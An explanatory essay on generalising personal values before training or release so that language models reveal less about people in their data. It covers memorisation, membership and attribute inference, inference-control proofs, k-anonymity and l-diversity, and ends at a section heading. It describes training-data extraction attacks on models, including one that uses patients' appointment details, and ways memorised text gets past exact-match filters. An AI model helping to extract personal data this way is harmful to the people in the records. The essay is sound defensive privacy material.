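# Generalising personal values before release to limit what language models reveal about people in their training data

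## What value generalisation is and what a language model can reveal

Value generalisation is a privacy measure that replaces a precise fact about a person with a broader one that is still true. For example, a birth date becomes a ten-year band, or a street address becomes a city. The replacement has to happen before release, when information passes to a party the data owner does not control, because nobody can take back a precise value once an outsider has read it.

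Value generalisation comes from database research, where it is used for inference control. Inference control limits both what a recipient can read directly and what they can deduce by combining all releases with prior knowledge. A language model trained on personal records raises the same problem, because details of individual records can appear in the text it produces even though users don't query it by row and column.

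### One note from a hospital

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model to draft discharge letters. Fine-tuning means taking a model that already handles general text and training it further on a smaller, specialised collection, here 5,000 discharge notes. One note is about a woman born on 14 March 1986 who lives in postcode 44227, works as a lawyer and has Fabry disease, a rare inherited metabolic disorder. The hospital is invented, but the example closely resembles an experiment in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026), in which models were fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic patient records. The sample patient in that paper has the same birth date.

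After value generalisation, the note describes a woman born in the 1980s, from a postcode beginning with 44, who works in a profession and has an inherited metabolic disorder. The hospital takes these replacements from a generalisation hierarchy, a tree in which each value is broader than the ones below it. For example, "lawyer" sits under "professional", which sits under "any occupation". Each step up the tree removes some detail, and the last step removes all that remains.

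Her name and patient number are direct identifiers, meaning that each identifies one person by itself. Value generalisation does little for them, since the only broader value for a name is something like "a patient". It works better for quasi-identifiers such as age, postcode and occupation, which do not identify anyone alone but may in combination. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that about half of the US population has a unique combination of a few attributes such as location, gender and date of birth. One common target for generalisation is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k-1 others. With k set to 10, at least nine other notes would have to show the same sex, decade, postcode area and class of occupation as hers.

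Several other measures also change the note, and people often discuss them as if they were interchangeable.

| Measure | Birth date becomes | Occupation becomes | Is the new text true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value generalisation | 1980–1989 | professional | Yes, but less precise |
| Deletion | nothing | nothing | No statement remains |
| Placeholder | DATE | OCCUPATION | Only the kind of fact remains |
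| Fictional substitute | 22 June 1985 | architect | No |
| Noise added to the value | 2 April 1986 | a randomly chosen job | Usually not |

Developers already use some of these. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes filters that delete "certain personal information" from the training data. Zhao and colleagues compared placeholders with fictional substitutes, and their rewriting model changed 14 March 1986 to 22 June 1985. They also tried adding noise to the training calculation instead of the notes. That technique can provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's records, can change the distribution of a computation's results. None of their conditions replaced a value with a broader one, so their results do not settle how well value generalisation works.

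A generalised value is still true, which makes it useful to both researchers and attackers. A researcher can still count professionals with metabolic disorders in the generalised notes, whereas that count would be unreliable if the values were fictional. An attacker can trust that "born in the 1980s" is correct and use it to rule out most of the population.

### Why a model retains personal details

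A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next receives a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A hospital note in the training data might contain the phrase "born on 14 March 1986". General patterns in hospital notes might justify giving that year a probability of 1 in 80, for a loss of about 6.3 bits. If the model instead gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. No rule of grammar or medicine determines the year, so the loss can fall that far only if the model retains something specific to this note, which is memorisation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*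 that memorising every continuation is the optimal solution to the training objective, taken literally.

Models memorise some passages and not others. They are more likely to memorise repeated text, which is common in hospital records because clinicians copy from earlier notes into new ones. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes models as especially likely to memorise atypical data, and atypical records tend to be the sensitive ones. For example, the record of a lawyer with Fabry disease poses a greater privacy risk than that of a pensioner with high blood pressure.

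Value generalisation changes what a model can memorise, but does not stop it from memorising. A model can memorise "born in the 1980s" just as it can memorise an exact date.

### Extraction, attribute inference and membership inference

Suppose the hospital takes no precautions and offers its letter-drafting model on a public web page. An outsider types the woman's name and the usual opening of a discharge note, and the model continues with her birth date and diagnosis. This is extraction, the recovery of memorised training content by querying or inspecting a model. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the category that US health-privacy law covers. A manual review of 200 outputs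 found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive material outside the standard definitions, such as family relationships and treatment details, which a filter for names and dates would miss.

Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact from context, so it needs no memorised value. Staab and colleagues give the example of a Reddit user who complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The user never named a city, but GPT-4 deduced Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. Across 520 real Reddit profiles, the best models of 2023 correctly named attributes such as location, income and sex about 85% of the time on the first guess. They could still infer many of these attributes after anonymisation software had cleaned the text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that current models can sometimes go further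 and name the account behind a set of Reddit comments with no other context, though accuracy varies greatly.

Coarsening one field may therefore achieve nothing if the hospital leaves the other fields precise. If the note gives the diagnosis as "inherited metabolic disorder" but still lists agalsidase, a drug for Fabry disease, any reader with a pharmacology reference can work out the original diagnosis, and so can a model, even one that never trained on the note.

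In membership inference, the attacker already holds the facts, perhaps the whole note, and tries to determine from the model's behaviour whether that record or person was in the training data. A simple version compares the probability the model assigns to the patient's note with the probabilities it assigns to similar notes from elsewhere. The attacker learns only a yes or no, but Brown and colleagues warn that membership in a clinical model's training set could reveal a person's disease. If all 5,000 training notes came from a clinic for metabolic disorders, a yes would disclose the patient's diagnosis even if the model had never produced any text about her.

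Two rates measure how well a membership inference attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack with a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1% is run on all 500,000 residents of the hospital's region. It flags 1,500 of the 5,000 patients and 4,950 people who were never in the data, so fewer than one flag in four is right. A more cautious attack that catches only 5% of members but wrongly flags one non-member in 10,000 would flag 250 patients and about 50 others. The second attack finds far fewer patients but is much more dangerous to those it finds, because about five in six of its flags are right. A claim about membership inference therefore means little without the false-positive rate.

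### The attacker and what the attacker already knows

These attacks can all be carried out by what the database literature calls a semi-honest attacker, someone who makes only permitted requests but tries to deduce secrets from the replies. Biskup, Tadros and Zarouali (2017), in *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows*, designed their system for such an attacker, a business partner who sends valid queries, keeps every answer and reasons over the whole history. Their software releases information only through declassification, a deliberate, controlled transfer from a protected area to one that outsiders can observe. During that transfer, it substitutes a broader value if the precise one would let the partner infer a secret.

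How much a generalised description reveals about someone depends on the attacker's background knowledge, meaning what the attacker knows about people or the population before seeing any release. If a woman is described as a professional born in the 1980s with a metabolic disorder, a stranger who reads this learns almost nothing about her. Her neighbour, who knows her age and job and saw the ambulance in May, may learn her diagnosis from the same description.

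Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested how much a language model reveals to attackers with different amounts of prior information. They trained the model on 378,035 identifiable clinical notes, with no coarsening. To separate memorised disclosure from guessing, they matched patients in the training data with patients outside it by age, sex and number of notes. An attacker who knew only public demographics, such as age, occupation and marital status, recovered sensitive diagnoses at chance level. An attacker who knew the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, last visit, provider and practice) scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients with the diagnosis above those without it. These figures describe a bad case, because the training set was designed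 to include only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

In that experiment, the attacker used the patient's birth date in the prompt, and a patient might also wish to hide that date. If the training notes gave only the decade of birth, the exact date in the prompt would no longer match them. That may weaken the attack, but the name and the visit date would still match.

### From planted secrets to matched comparisons

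Early demonstrations of extraction used models far smaller than today's, but they established the methods. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. The planted sentence was a canary, an invented record placed in training data to measure leakage. To check that the effect did not depend on planting, they trained models on the emails of Enron employees and extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they tested for.

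Two years later Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They picked out samples to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with a reference such as a smaller model. With help from GPT-2's creators, they checked 1,800 of these and confirmed that 604 were memorised, including one that contained a person's full name, address, email, phone and fax numbers. (The resulting 33.5%, which they call a "true positive rate", is the share of checked samples that were memorised, not the share of training examples that the attack found.) In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT as well (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

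These studies did not clearly separate memorisation from good guessing. A capable model can complete many sentences it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares every suspected training passage with matched passages that the model cannot have seen. The tester picks a false-positive rate in advance and uses the unseen passages to set the cutoff. With 999 unseen passages and a rate of 1%, a suspected passage must score higher than the tenth-highest of them. On Wikipedia text, one model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of its training passages, but also of 1.84% of unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

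Under their definition, a passage is extractable memorisation if it clears the matched cutoff and an attacker can generate it with near certainty within a realistic number of queries. The second condition excludes a lot of text. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met the test for memorisation, but only 12.3% would be generated word for word within 100,000 queries.

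This distinction matters for generalised data because coarse values are easier to guess. A model that never saw the woman's note has perhaps a one in 30,000 chance of guessing her exact birth date, but about a one in nine chance of guessing the decade. A tester who only counts correct answers may therefore find more "leaks" after generalisation than before, although each one discloses less. The tester has to compare the results with those for similar patients outside the training data.

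Anyone who applies the measure, or has to judge a claim that it worked, needs to know whether training on coarser values, or coarsening the answers, reduces what the model reveals about the woman. They also need to know whether an attacker can still tell that her note was among the 5,000 if the model no longer outputs her birth date and diagnosis.

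## How inference control chooses a coarser value

In the generalised version of the hospital's note, the lawyer became "a professional". Whether that is broad enough depends on what the hospital wants to hide and what the reader already knows. Biskup and colleagues developed software that coarsens values before a business partner sees them. It uses an algorithm to decide whether a value is broad enough, and they proved that the algorithm works under stated conditions.

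### States, secrets and the attacker's view

The method starts by listing every possible version of the data, each of which is called an information state. Suppose the hospital's database holds one fact about the woman, her occupation, which can only be engineer, lawyer, dancer or writer. There are then four states. If the database also held her diagnosis, and there were 50 possibilities, there would be 200 states, one for each combination.

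A secret is a set of states. To hide that the woman is a lawyer, the hospital declares the set {lawyer} secret. In the larger database, the secret "she has Fabry disease" would be the set of four states in which she has that disease, one for each occupation. An owner can also protect a combination, such as a lawyer with Fabry disease, while allowing either fact to be revealed alone.

The software also records the partner's previous view, the set of states that the partner cannot yet rule out. This set begins as the states that fit the partner's background knowledge and shrinks as replies arrive. It always contains the true state, because every released value is true. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) defines an attacker's knowledge in much the same way, as the set of starting conditions that fit everything the attacker has observed.

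With these pieces, Biskup and colleagues can write down exactly what confidentiality means. If K is the partner's current set of possible states, then at every moment:

K ⊄ S, for every secret S in the policy

K must always contain at least one state outside each secret set. If the secret is that the woman is a lawyer, a partner may narrow her occupation to {engineer, lawyer} but not to {lawyer}.

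Before releasing a value, the software works out what each possible value would reveal. It sorts the states into blocks, one for each value, so that a block contains exactly the states that would produce that value. This is easy for the occupation field, where each of the four values has a block of one state. It is harder when a program reveals something indirectly. If the hospital's booking page offers evening appointments to lawyers and morning appointments to everyone else, the offer of an evening appointment reveals that the patient is a lawyer, even though it doesn't mention occupation. The software therefore traces every branch the program could have taken, including those it did not take, and records which states lead to which output.

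### From a harmful value to a coarser one

The software next compares each block with the partner's previous view. If the states that appear in both all lie inside a secret, that value is harmful. This check covers every value the field could have, as well as the true one. Its result is the security configuration, which lists the possible values and, for each secret S, the set of harmful ones:

I(S) = {w : B(w) ∩ prev ⊆ S}

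Here B(w) is the block for value w and prev is the previous view. If "lawyer" is the only secret and the partner knows nothing yet, I(S) contains just "lawyer". If no value is harmful, the partner receives the precise value.

Otherwise the software looks up the value in a distortion table, which gives the replacement that the partner will see for each possible value. Values that share a replacement form a cluster. No cluster may consist entirely of values that are harmful to the same secret, because the partner could then deduce that secret from the replacement alone.

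Biskup and colleagues fill in the table by subtree generalisation, a technique from the literature on k-anonymity. In their example hierarchy, "professional" covers engineer and lawyer, "artist" covers dancer and writer, and "any occupation" covers everything. The algorithm starts at each harmful value and climbs the tree until it reaches a parent that also covers at least one value outside the harmful set. It then replaces every value under that parent with the parent itself and keeps values elsewhere in the tree precise. Because the algorithm stops at the first such parent, the partner loses no more detail than the tree and the policy require.

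| True occupation | Released if the secret is "lawyer" | Released if the secret is "engineer or lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | professional | any occupation |
| Lawyer | professional | any occupation |
| Dancer | dancer | any occupation |
| Writer | writer | any occupation |

When only "lawyer" is secret, the algorithm can go one step up to "professional", since a professional could also be an engineer. When the hospital wants to hide that the woman is in either profession, the secret is the set {engineer, lawyer}. "Professional" would then reveal the secret because it covers exactly those two values, so the algorithm has to go up to the root. Dancers and writers then lose their precise values as well.

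The result depends on how the hospital writes its policy. If it lists {engineer} and {lawyer} as two separate secrets, inference control allows "professional", because the partner learns that one of the secrets is true without learning which. Biskup and colleagues admit that this is counter-intuitive. A hospital that wants to hide whether someone is a professional must put both occupations in one set, {engineer, lawyer}.

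After each release, the software updates the partner's view by keeping only the states that could have led to the released value. Once the partner has read "professional", the view is {engineer, lawyer}. Suppose the partner later asks whether the woman is an engineer. The answer "no" would be harmless on its own, since she could still be a lawyer, a dancer or a writer, but after the earlier reply it would leave only "lawyer". The software must therefore give the same uninformative reply whether the true answer is yes or no.

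The stage of a calculation at which values are coarsened also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds two numbers between 0 and 3, and for each number the value 3 is secret. The actual numbers are 2 and 1. If the program generalises them before adding, 2 becomes "2 to 3" and 1 stays as it is. The sum is then 3 or 4, and the smallest interval in the hierarchy that contains both is "0 to 6", so the partner learns nothing. If the program adds first, the only harmful total is 6, because both numbers must then be 3. The software groups 6 with 4 and 5, and the partner receives the exact total of 3.

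### Why harmless values have to change too

In the table above, engineers become "professional" even though nobody wants to hide that they are engineers. If the hospital coarsened the value only for lawyers, engineers would still appear as "engineer", and anyone who knew the rule could read "professional" as "lawyer". A refusal causes the same problem if it occurs only when the true answer is secret.

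Biskup and colleagues prevent this by building the distortion table from the policy, the possible values and the partner's previous view, but not the true value. The true value only determines which entry applies. Their proof holds even if the partner knows the policy and the whole table, so the protection does not rely on keeping the method secret.

A method that looks at the real data to decide how much to coarsen can reveal the values it is meant to hide. *Anonymization with Worst-Case Distribution-Based Background Knowledge* (2009) cites earlier work which found that an anonymiser's habit of generalising as little as possible can itself serve as background knowledge. Suppose a hospital publishes diagnoses by postcode, and merges two areas only when every patient in one of them has Fabry disease. One area has two patients and the other has four. The merged list shows two cases among six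 patients, which suggests that each patient has a one in three chance of having the disease. But a reader who knows the merging rule and the number of patients in each area can work out that both patients in the smaller area have it, because two cases cannot account for all four patients in the larger one.

A hospital can avoid this particular leak by choosing its bands in advance, without looking at who has which disease. For example, it could replace every birth date with its decade. Some values will then be broader than necessary.

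### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and a language model, whose possible replies nobody can list, puts several of them in doubt.

The values to be released must come from a finite set fixed in advance. The program must also always finish, and must always give the same result for the same data and request. The Java prototype handled only programs without loops, and only fields with a fixed list of values.

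The software must also track information flow correctly. If it misses the fact that only lawyers get evening appointments, it will approve the word "evening" and the rest of the proof will be useless. Information may leave the protected area only through declassification, where the check takes place. A compiler enforces this by rejecting any program that would let protected data out another way. The proof does not cover response times, because it assumes the attacker cannot access the software's internal clock. It therefore does not rule out an attacker telling a lawyer's record from an engineer's by how long the reply takes.

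The history has to be complete as well. The software keeps a separate view for each partner, so two partners who share their replies may know more than either view records. If one partner has read "professional" and another has learned that the woman is not an engineer, together they can infer that she is a lawyer.

The hardest condition for a data owner to check is that the model of the partner's background knowledge is correct. Suppose the partner once worked at an engineering firm with the woman's husband and knows that she is not an engineer. The previous view should then be {lawyer, dancer, writer}. If the hospital does not know this and starts with all four occupations, the software releases "professional" and the partner deduces "lawyer". With the correct view, the algorithm would have released "any occupation" instead. The proof excludes the case where the partner already knows the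 secret, because no release policy can protect it then.

Finally, the partner has to be semi-honest. Askarov and Myers describe a server that withholds new data until an embargo has passed, but relies on the requester to supply the time of the request. A requester who gives a false time receives the data early through the approved release mechanism. Anyone who controls an input to the release decision can defeat it by falsifying that input, however carefully the owner chose the coarser values.

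### Certainty and probability

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee rules out only certainty. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients are professionals, and 95% of those professionals are lawyers. Someone who knows these figures gives the woman a 19% chance of being a lawyer before any release, and a 95% chance after reading "professional". The release still satisfies the condition of Biskup and colleagues because "engineer" remains possible. The previous view records which states are possible, but not how likely they are.

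*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) instead limits how strongly an attacker may believe a secret. Its system, Angerona, has a threshold for each secret. For example, a policy might require that a particular user's belief that a patient has cancer stay below 50%. Angerona represents the user's initial beliefs as a probability for every possible state of the database and updates them by Bayes' rule after each answer. It assumes that the user initially gives every permitted state a nonzero probability. With the threshold at 1, a belief below it therefore means that the secret is false in at least one state that is still possible, which is the standard that Biskup and colleagues use.

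In one example, a malicious researcher called Mallory wants to know whether Carl has lung cancer. Every patient has a 5% chance of the disease. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with the disease adds another 15. Carl and his father Bob smoke, but his mother Alice does not. Mallory initially puts the chance that Carl has cancer at about 35%. Learning that Alice has it raises this to 49.5%, and learning that Bob has it too raises it to 60%, although Mallory has seen nothing about Carl's diagnosis.

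If Carl's diagnosis were the only secret, with a threshold of 50%, Angerona would answer the question about Alice and then refuse the one about Bob, even if Bob were healthy. (In the full example the parents' diagnoses are also secret, so it refuses both questions.) Before answering, Angerona tests the effect of both a yes and a no, and it refuses if either would take the user's belief to the threshold. If it tested only the true answer, Mallory could infer from a refusal that Bob had cancer, just as coarsening only the lawyers would expose them.

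Angerona either answers exactly or refuses, and never substitutes a coarser value. But its test could be applied to a generalisation hierarchy. With a threshold of 50%, "professional" would fail in the hospital example because it raises the reader's belief to 95%. The hospital would have to release "any occupation", which leaves the belief at 19%.

Calculating these beliefs exactly is too slow in general, so Guarnieri and colleagues identified a restricted class of probability models for which it is practical. On synthetic data with up to 100,000 patients and a policy of 100 secrets, their prototype took under 300 milliseconds to check each question. A larger obstacle is that someone has to specify the attacker's initial beliefs, and Guarnieri and colleagues say that how to do this precisely is an open problem. A hospital that thinks half of its professionals are lawyers would expect "professional"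 to leave a reader 50% sure that the person is a lawyer, and might accept that under a threshold of 60%. But a neighbour who knows that nearly all the professionals in town work at the law courts would be far more than 60% sure.

The probabilistic standard is better for most personal data, since a reader who is 95% sure of a diagnosis can do almost as much harm as one who is certain. But it requires more knowledge about the attacker, and the guarantee doesn't hold if that knowledge is wrong. A claim that a system "prevents inference" means little unless it specifies which of the two standards was used and what the attacker was assumed to know.

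### k-anonymity and ℓ-diversity

The best-known standard for generalised data requires no list of secrets and no model of the attacker's beliefs. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) addresses a simpler attack, in which someone matches a table without names against a list with names. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers medical data that it believed was anonymous, covering about 135,000 state employees and their families. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Six people on it shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one in his postcode, so his birth date, sex and postcode were enough to find his medical records. Sweeney had earlier estimated that this combination was probably unique for 87% of the US population.

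In a k-anonymous table, this kind of matching always produces at least k candidates. Sweeney's definition assumes that the owner can identify every attribute that also appears in outside sources, which is harder for free text than for a table. If the owner misses one, the real groups may be much smaller than k.

k-anonymity counts the people in a table, whereas the rule of Biskup and colleagues compares values that a person might have. A release can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the woman is the only professional in the hospital's data. With "lawyer" as the secret, "professional" satisfies Biskup and colleagues, because the partner cannot exclude that she is an engineer. It fails even 2-anonymity, because nobody else shares the description. Now suppose ten patients have identical quasi-identifiers and all ten have Fabry disease. The table may be 10-anonymous, but anyone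 who knows that a certain woman is in that group knows her diagnosis.

Sweeney's example, a 2-anonymous table of 11 patients, shows this weakness. It includes two Black women born in 1965 with the same partial postcode, and both have hypertension. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call exploiting this weakness a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it might succeed. They imagine a table of 60,000 people, divided into 12,000 groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to age or postcode. The chance that all five members of a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or one in 81, so about 148 groups would be uniform, revealing the diagnoses of about 740 people.

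In that example, using groups of ten would bring the calculated number of uniform groups in the whole table below one. But real diagnoses are not spread at random, and everyone in a large group from a specialist clinic may have the same disease. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) notes that increasing k cannot eliminate the problem, because k-anonymity does not constrain the sensitive values within a group.

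Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity to supply that constraint. A group is ℓ-diverse if it contains at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values, and a table is ℓ-diverse if all its groups are. One way to make "well-represented" precise is to use entropy, which is higher when the values are more evenly spread. If p(s) is the share of a group with sensitive value s, every group must satisfy:

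−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ

A group divided equally between two diagnoses meets entropy ℓ-diversity for ℓ = 2. A group in which 95% have one diagnosis and 5% have another also contains two diagnoses, but it meets the condition only up to about ℓ = 1.2. Entropy ℓ-diversity can therefore exclude the kind of imbalance that the certainty standard of Biskup and colleagues allows.

An attacker with background knowledge may still be able to tell the members of a mixed group apart. Machanavajjhala and colleagues derive a formula for what someone should believe after finding a person's group in the table. Let n(s) be the number of people in the group with diagnosis s. Let r(s) be how common s is among people with exactly this person's details, divided by how common it is among everyone who fits the coarser description. Then:

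belief in s = n(s) r(s) / Σ n(s′) r(s′)

The sum runs over all the diagnoses. In their example, a 21-year-old Japanese patient called Umeko is in a group of four, where two have heart disease and two have a viral infection. Based on the counts alone, the two diagnoses are equally likely. Suppose the attacker knows that heart disease is a tenth as common among young Japanese people as among everyone who fits the coarse description. The weights are 2 × 0.1 for heart disease and 2 × 1 for a viral infection, so the attacker is about 91% sure that Umeko has the infection.

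A hospital could in principle use this formula to test every release, but it would need to know the true rates of disease and what each attacker knows about them. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because attackers know different things. If a disease were common among people aged 30 to 50 but rare among doctors of that age, a stranger who knew only a patient's age would reach the opposite conclusion from one who also knew the patient was a doctor.

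ℓ-diversity avoids the need for these figures. If a group contains ℓ well-represented diagnoses, an attacker needs ℓ−1 facts of the kind "she does not have diabetes" to be left with one. A hospital that sets ℓ to 4 is betting that no neighbour knows three such facts about the same patient.

Neighbours also know facts that link one person's diagnosis to another's. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007) gives the example of a married couple, Charlie and Hannah, who both went to hospital. From the published table, their neighbour Alice puts the chance that Charlie has flu at 2 in 5. When she also reasons that Charlie must have flu if Hannah does, the chance rises to 10 in 19. She has not ruled out any diagnosis for Charlie, so counting facts such as "he does not have diabetes" would miss what she knows.

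A stricter alternative, t-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be roughly the same as in the whole table. Finding someone's group then reveals little more about them than knowing that they are in the table. But if the table comes from a clinic for metabolic disorders, knowing that someone is in it reveals what kind of disease they have, even if every group matches the whole table perfectly.

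## Choosing where to generalise: training data, answers or scores

The hospital can reduce precision at three points. It can generalise the notes before training, so that the model learns only from "born in the 1980s". It can train on the original notes and generalise each answer before the user sees it. If its interface also returns scores (the probabilities that the model gives to its words), the hospital can round or withhold them. Rounding scores doesn't generalise the woman's details, but researchers tried it as a privacy defence for a similar reason. Less precise output should give an attacker less information.

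Coarsening values early in a calculation loses more detail, as the example of adding two numbers showed, but Biskup and colleagues point out that the software then has less to monitor. This matters much more for a language model, because nobody can yet trace a single note through training to an answer.

### Coarsening the notes before training

If the hospital coarsens the notes before training, the model is trained only on the coarse values. Even an attacker who sees every answer, every score and the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) can at most recover the coarse notes in full. The hospital can therefore check those notes once, as if it were about to publish them, and does not have to predict what anyone will ask.

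*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a similar requirement as an equation. In simplified form:

θ′ = Train(θ, V(D))

θ is the weights before a training update and θ′ is the weights after it. D is all the data, and V(D) is the part the policy allows the system to use, which for the hospital is the coarse notes. Every update must satisfy the equation. A single training run on the original notes violates it, and the hospital cannot undo this by later filtering what the model looks up. Labelling the sensitive notes before training is not enough either, because nothing guarantees that the trained model will follow the labels.

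The protection covers only what the model learns from these notes. The base model has already trained on a great deal of other text, so if the woman's law firm once published her birthday, the fine-tuned model may still output it. An attacker can also combine information from models trained on different versions of the same notes. If this year's model learned "1980–1989" and next year's learns "1985–1994", someone who extracts both knows she was born between 1985 and 1989. A hospital that retrains regularly should keep the same bands.

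The main drawback of generalising training data is that it makes the model less useful. A model trained only on notes that say "inherited metabolic disorder" cannot learn from them how doctors treat Fabry disease. Generalising birth dates is less of a problem, because ordinary software can insert the exact date from the patient's file after the model has drafted the letter. That file then needs its own access controls.

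This option is also available only before training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where models' data comes from, reports that there is no general way to erase data from a trained model. If the hospital has already trained on precise notes, it has to retrain from the model it started with.

### Why the proof does not carry over to answers

If the hospital instead trains on the original notes and uses inference control to guard the answers, few of the conditions behind Biskup and colleagues' proof still hold.

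| Condition | Notes before training | Answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can list every possible value | Yes for fields such as occupation, no for free text | No, there are too many possible replies | Yes for one rounded score |
| The same request always gives the same result | Yes, with a fixed replacement table | Only with random sampling switched off | Yes, for a fixed model and text |
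| The owner can trace which secrets affect a value | Yes for fields, with difficulty for free text | No | No |
| Information has only one way out | Yes, if no precise copy reaches training | No, if users can also get scores or weights | No, the answer itself is another way out |
| The owner knows what each recipient has already seen | Yes, if the bands never change | Not on a public interface | Not on a public interface |

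A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 10²²⁵ different replies of 50 tokens, too many for software to sort into blocks as it would sort four occupations.

Tracing an answer to the notes that influenced it is an even more basic obstacle. To find out exactly how the woman's note affected an answer, the hospital would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results. *STRIDE* (2026) describes retraining as the most rigorous test of a training example's influence, but says it takes too much computation to repeat for large language models. Testing each of 5,000 notes would require 5,000 extra training runs. Even then, the hospital could miss a leak. If a clinician had copied the woman's diagnosis into a second note, removing either note alone might not change the answer.

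*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes methods that use less computation because they estimate each example's influence without retraining. These estimates can help a developer find bad training data, but they cannot support the proof, which fails if the software misses even one flow of information. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to report which dataset an answer came from. It tags whole datasets because tagging every training example would take too much computation and would not fit how models learn. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a tag such as "discharge notes" whose secret is at risk.

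The safe assumption would be that every answer depends on every note. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result of making this assumption about text in a model's input. The output has to carry the security labels of everything in the input, and soon every piece of data carries every label. If the hospital made the same assumption about its training notes, its software would have to treat each answer as a possible leak about every patient.

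Keeping a separate history for each user fails because one person can open many accounts and ask a harmless-looking question from each. Twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one day from the 3,653 days of the 1980s. The hospital could safely pool all its users into a single history, but each user's questions would then use up the detail available to everyone else.

Controls on answers or scores don't apply if the hospital publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the hospital's software.

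### Filters that block exact text

The hospital can add a filter on answers after training, which is a great practical advantage. But a filter that looks for copied text protects people much less than value generalisation does. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one that blocks all verbatim copying, and showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that training data still gets out.

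Their filter checks each token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens from a stored list of training text, the model has to choose another. The list for an 800-gigabyte text collection takes up 40.5 gigabytes if it includes every ten-token run, or 1.6 gigabytes if it leaves out runs that occur only once. In their main experiments, they listed only runs that occurred at least ten times.

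That shortcut makes sense for software licences and famous speeches, which are repeated all over the web, but it would leave out a patient's note that occurs once. A hospital with 5,000 notes could list everything, but a birth date is shorter than ten tokens, so the model could still state it in a new sentence.

Memorised text also got past the filter without an attacker. The models changed the spelling, punctuation or spacing, or used a synonym, and then continued the memorised text. Many of the failures were lists of numbers, which in a hospital could be test results. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar weakness in its option to block suggestions that matched public code. With the option on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function in its original form, but reproduced it when the request used French variable names.

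Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much exact matching misses in later models. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked at the next 50. Any continuation within five edits of the original counted as a near copy, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. The risk for a passage is the total probability of all its near copies:

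risk = Σ p(v | opening), summed over every continuation v within five edits of the original

More than a trillion continuations are within two replacements of a given passage, so the researchers searched only the most probable ones, which makes their results minimum values. They counted a passage as extractable if the total probability was at least one in 1,000.

On Wikipedia text, 1.42% of training passages were extractable word for word from the open model OLMo 2 32B, or 2.57% when near copies were counted. For articles written after the model's training, the rate stayed close to zero. Counting near copies made another 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* extractable from Llama 2 70B, and 1,289 of those had no chance of appearing word for word. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed by a space next to a dash. A filter that compared exact strings could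 miss that version.

Counting edits is a poor guide to whether a personal fact has leaked. If a woman was born on 14 March 1986, the answer "14 March 1968" is nearly identical to the true date but gives an attacker the wrong date of birth. An answer that she shares a birthday with Einstein reveals the correct day and month without repeating any of the words.

### What a filter on meaning would have to recognise

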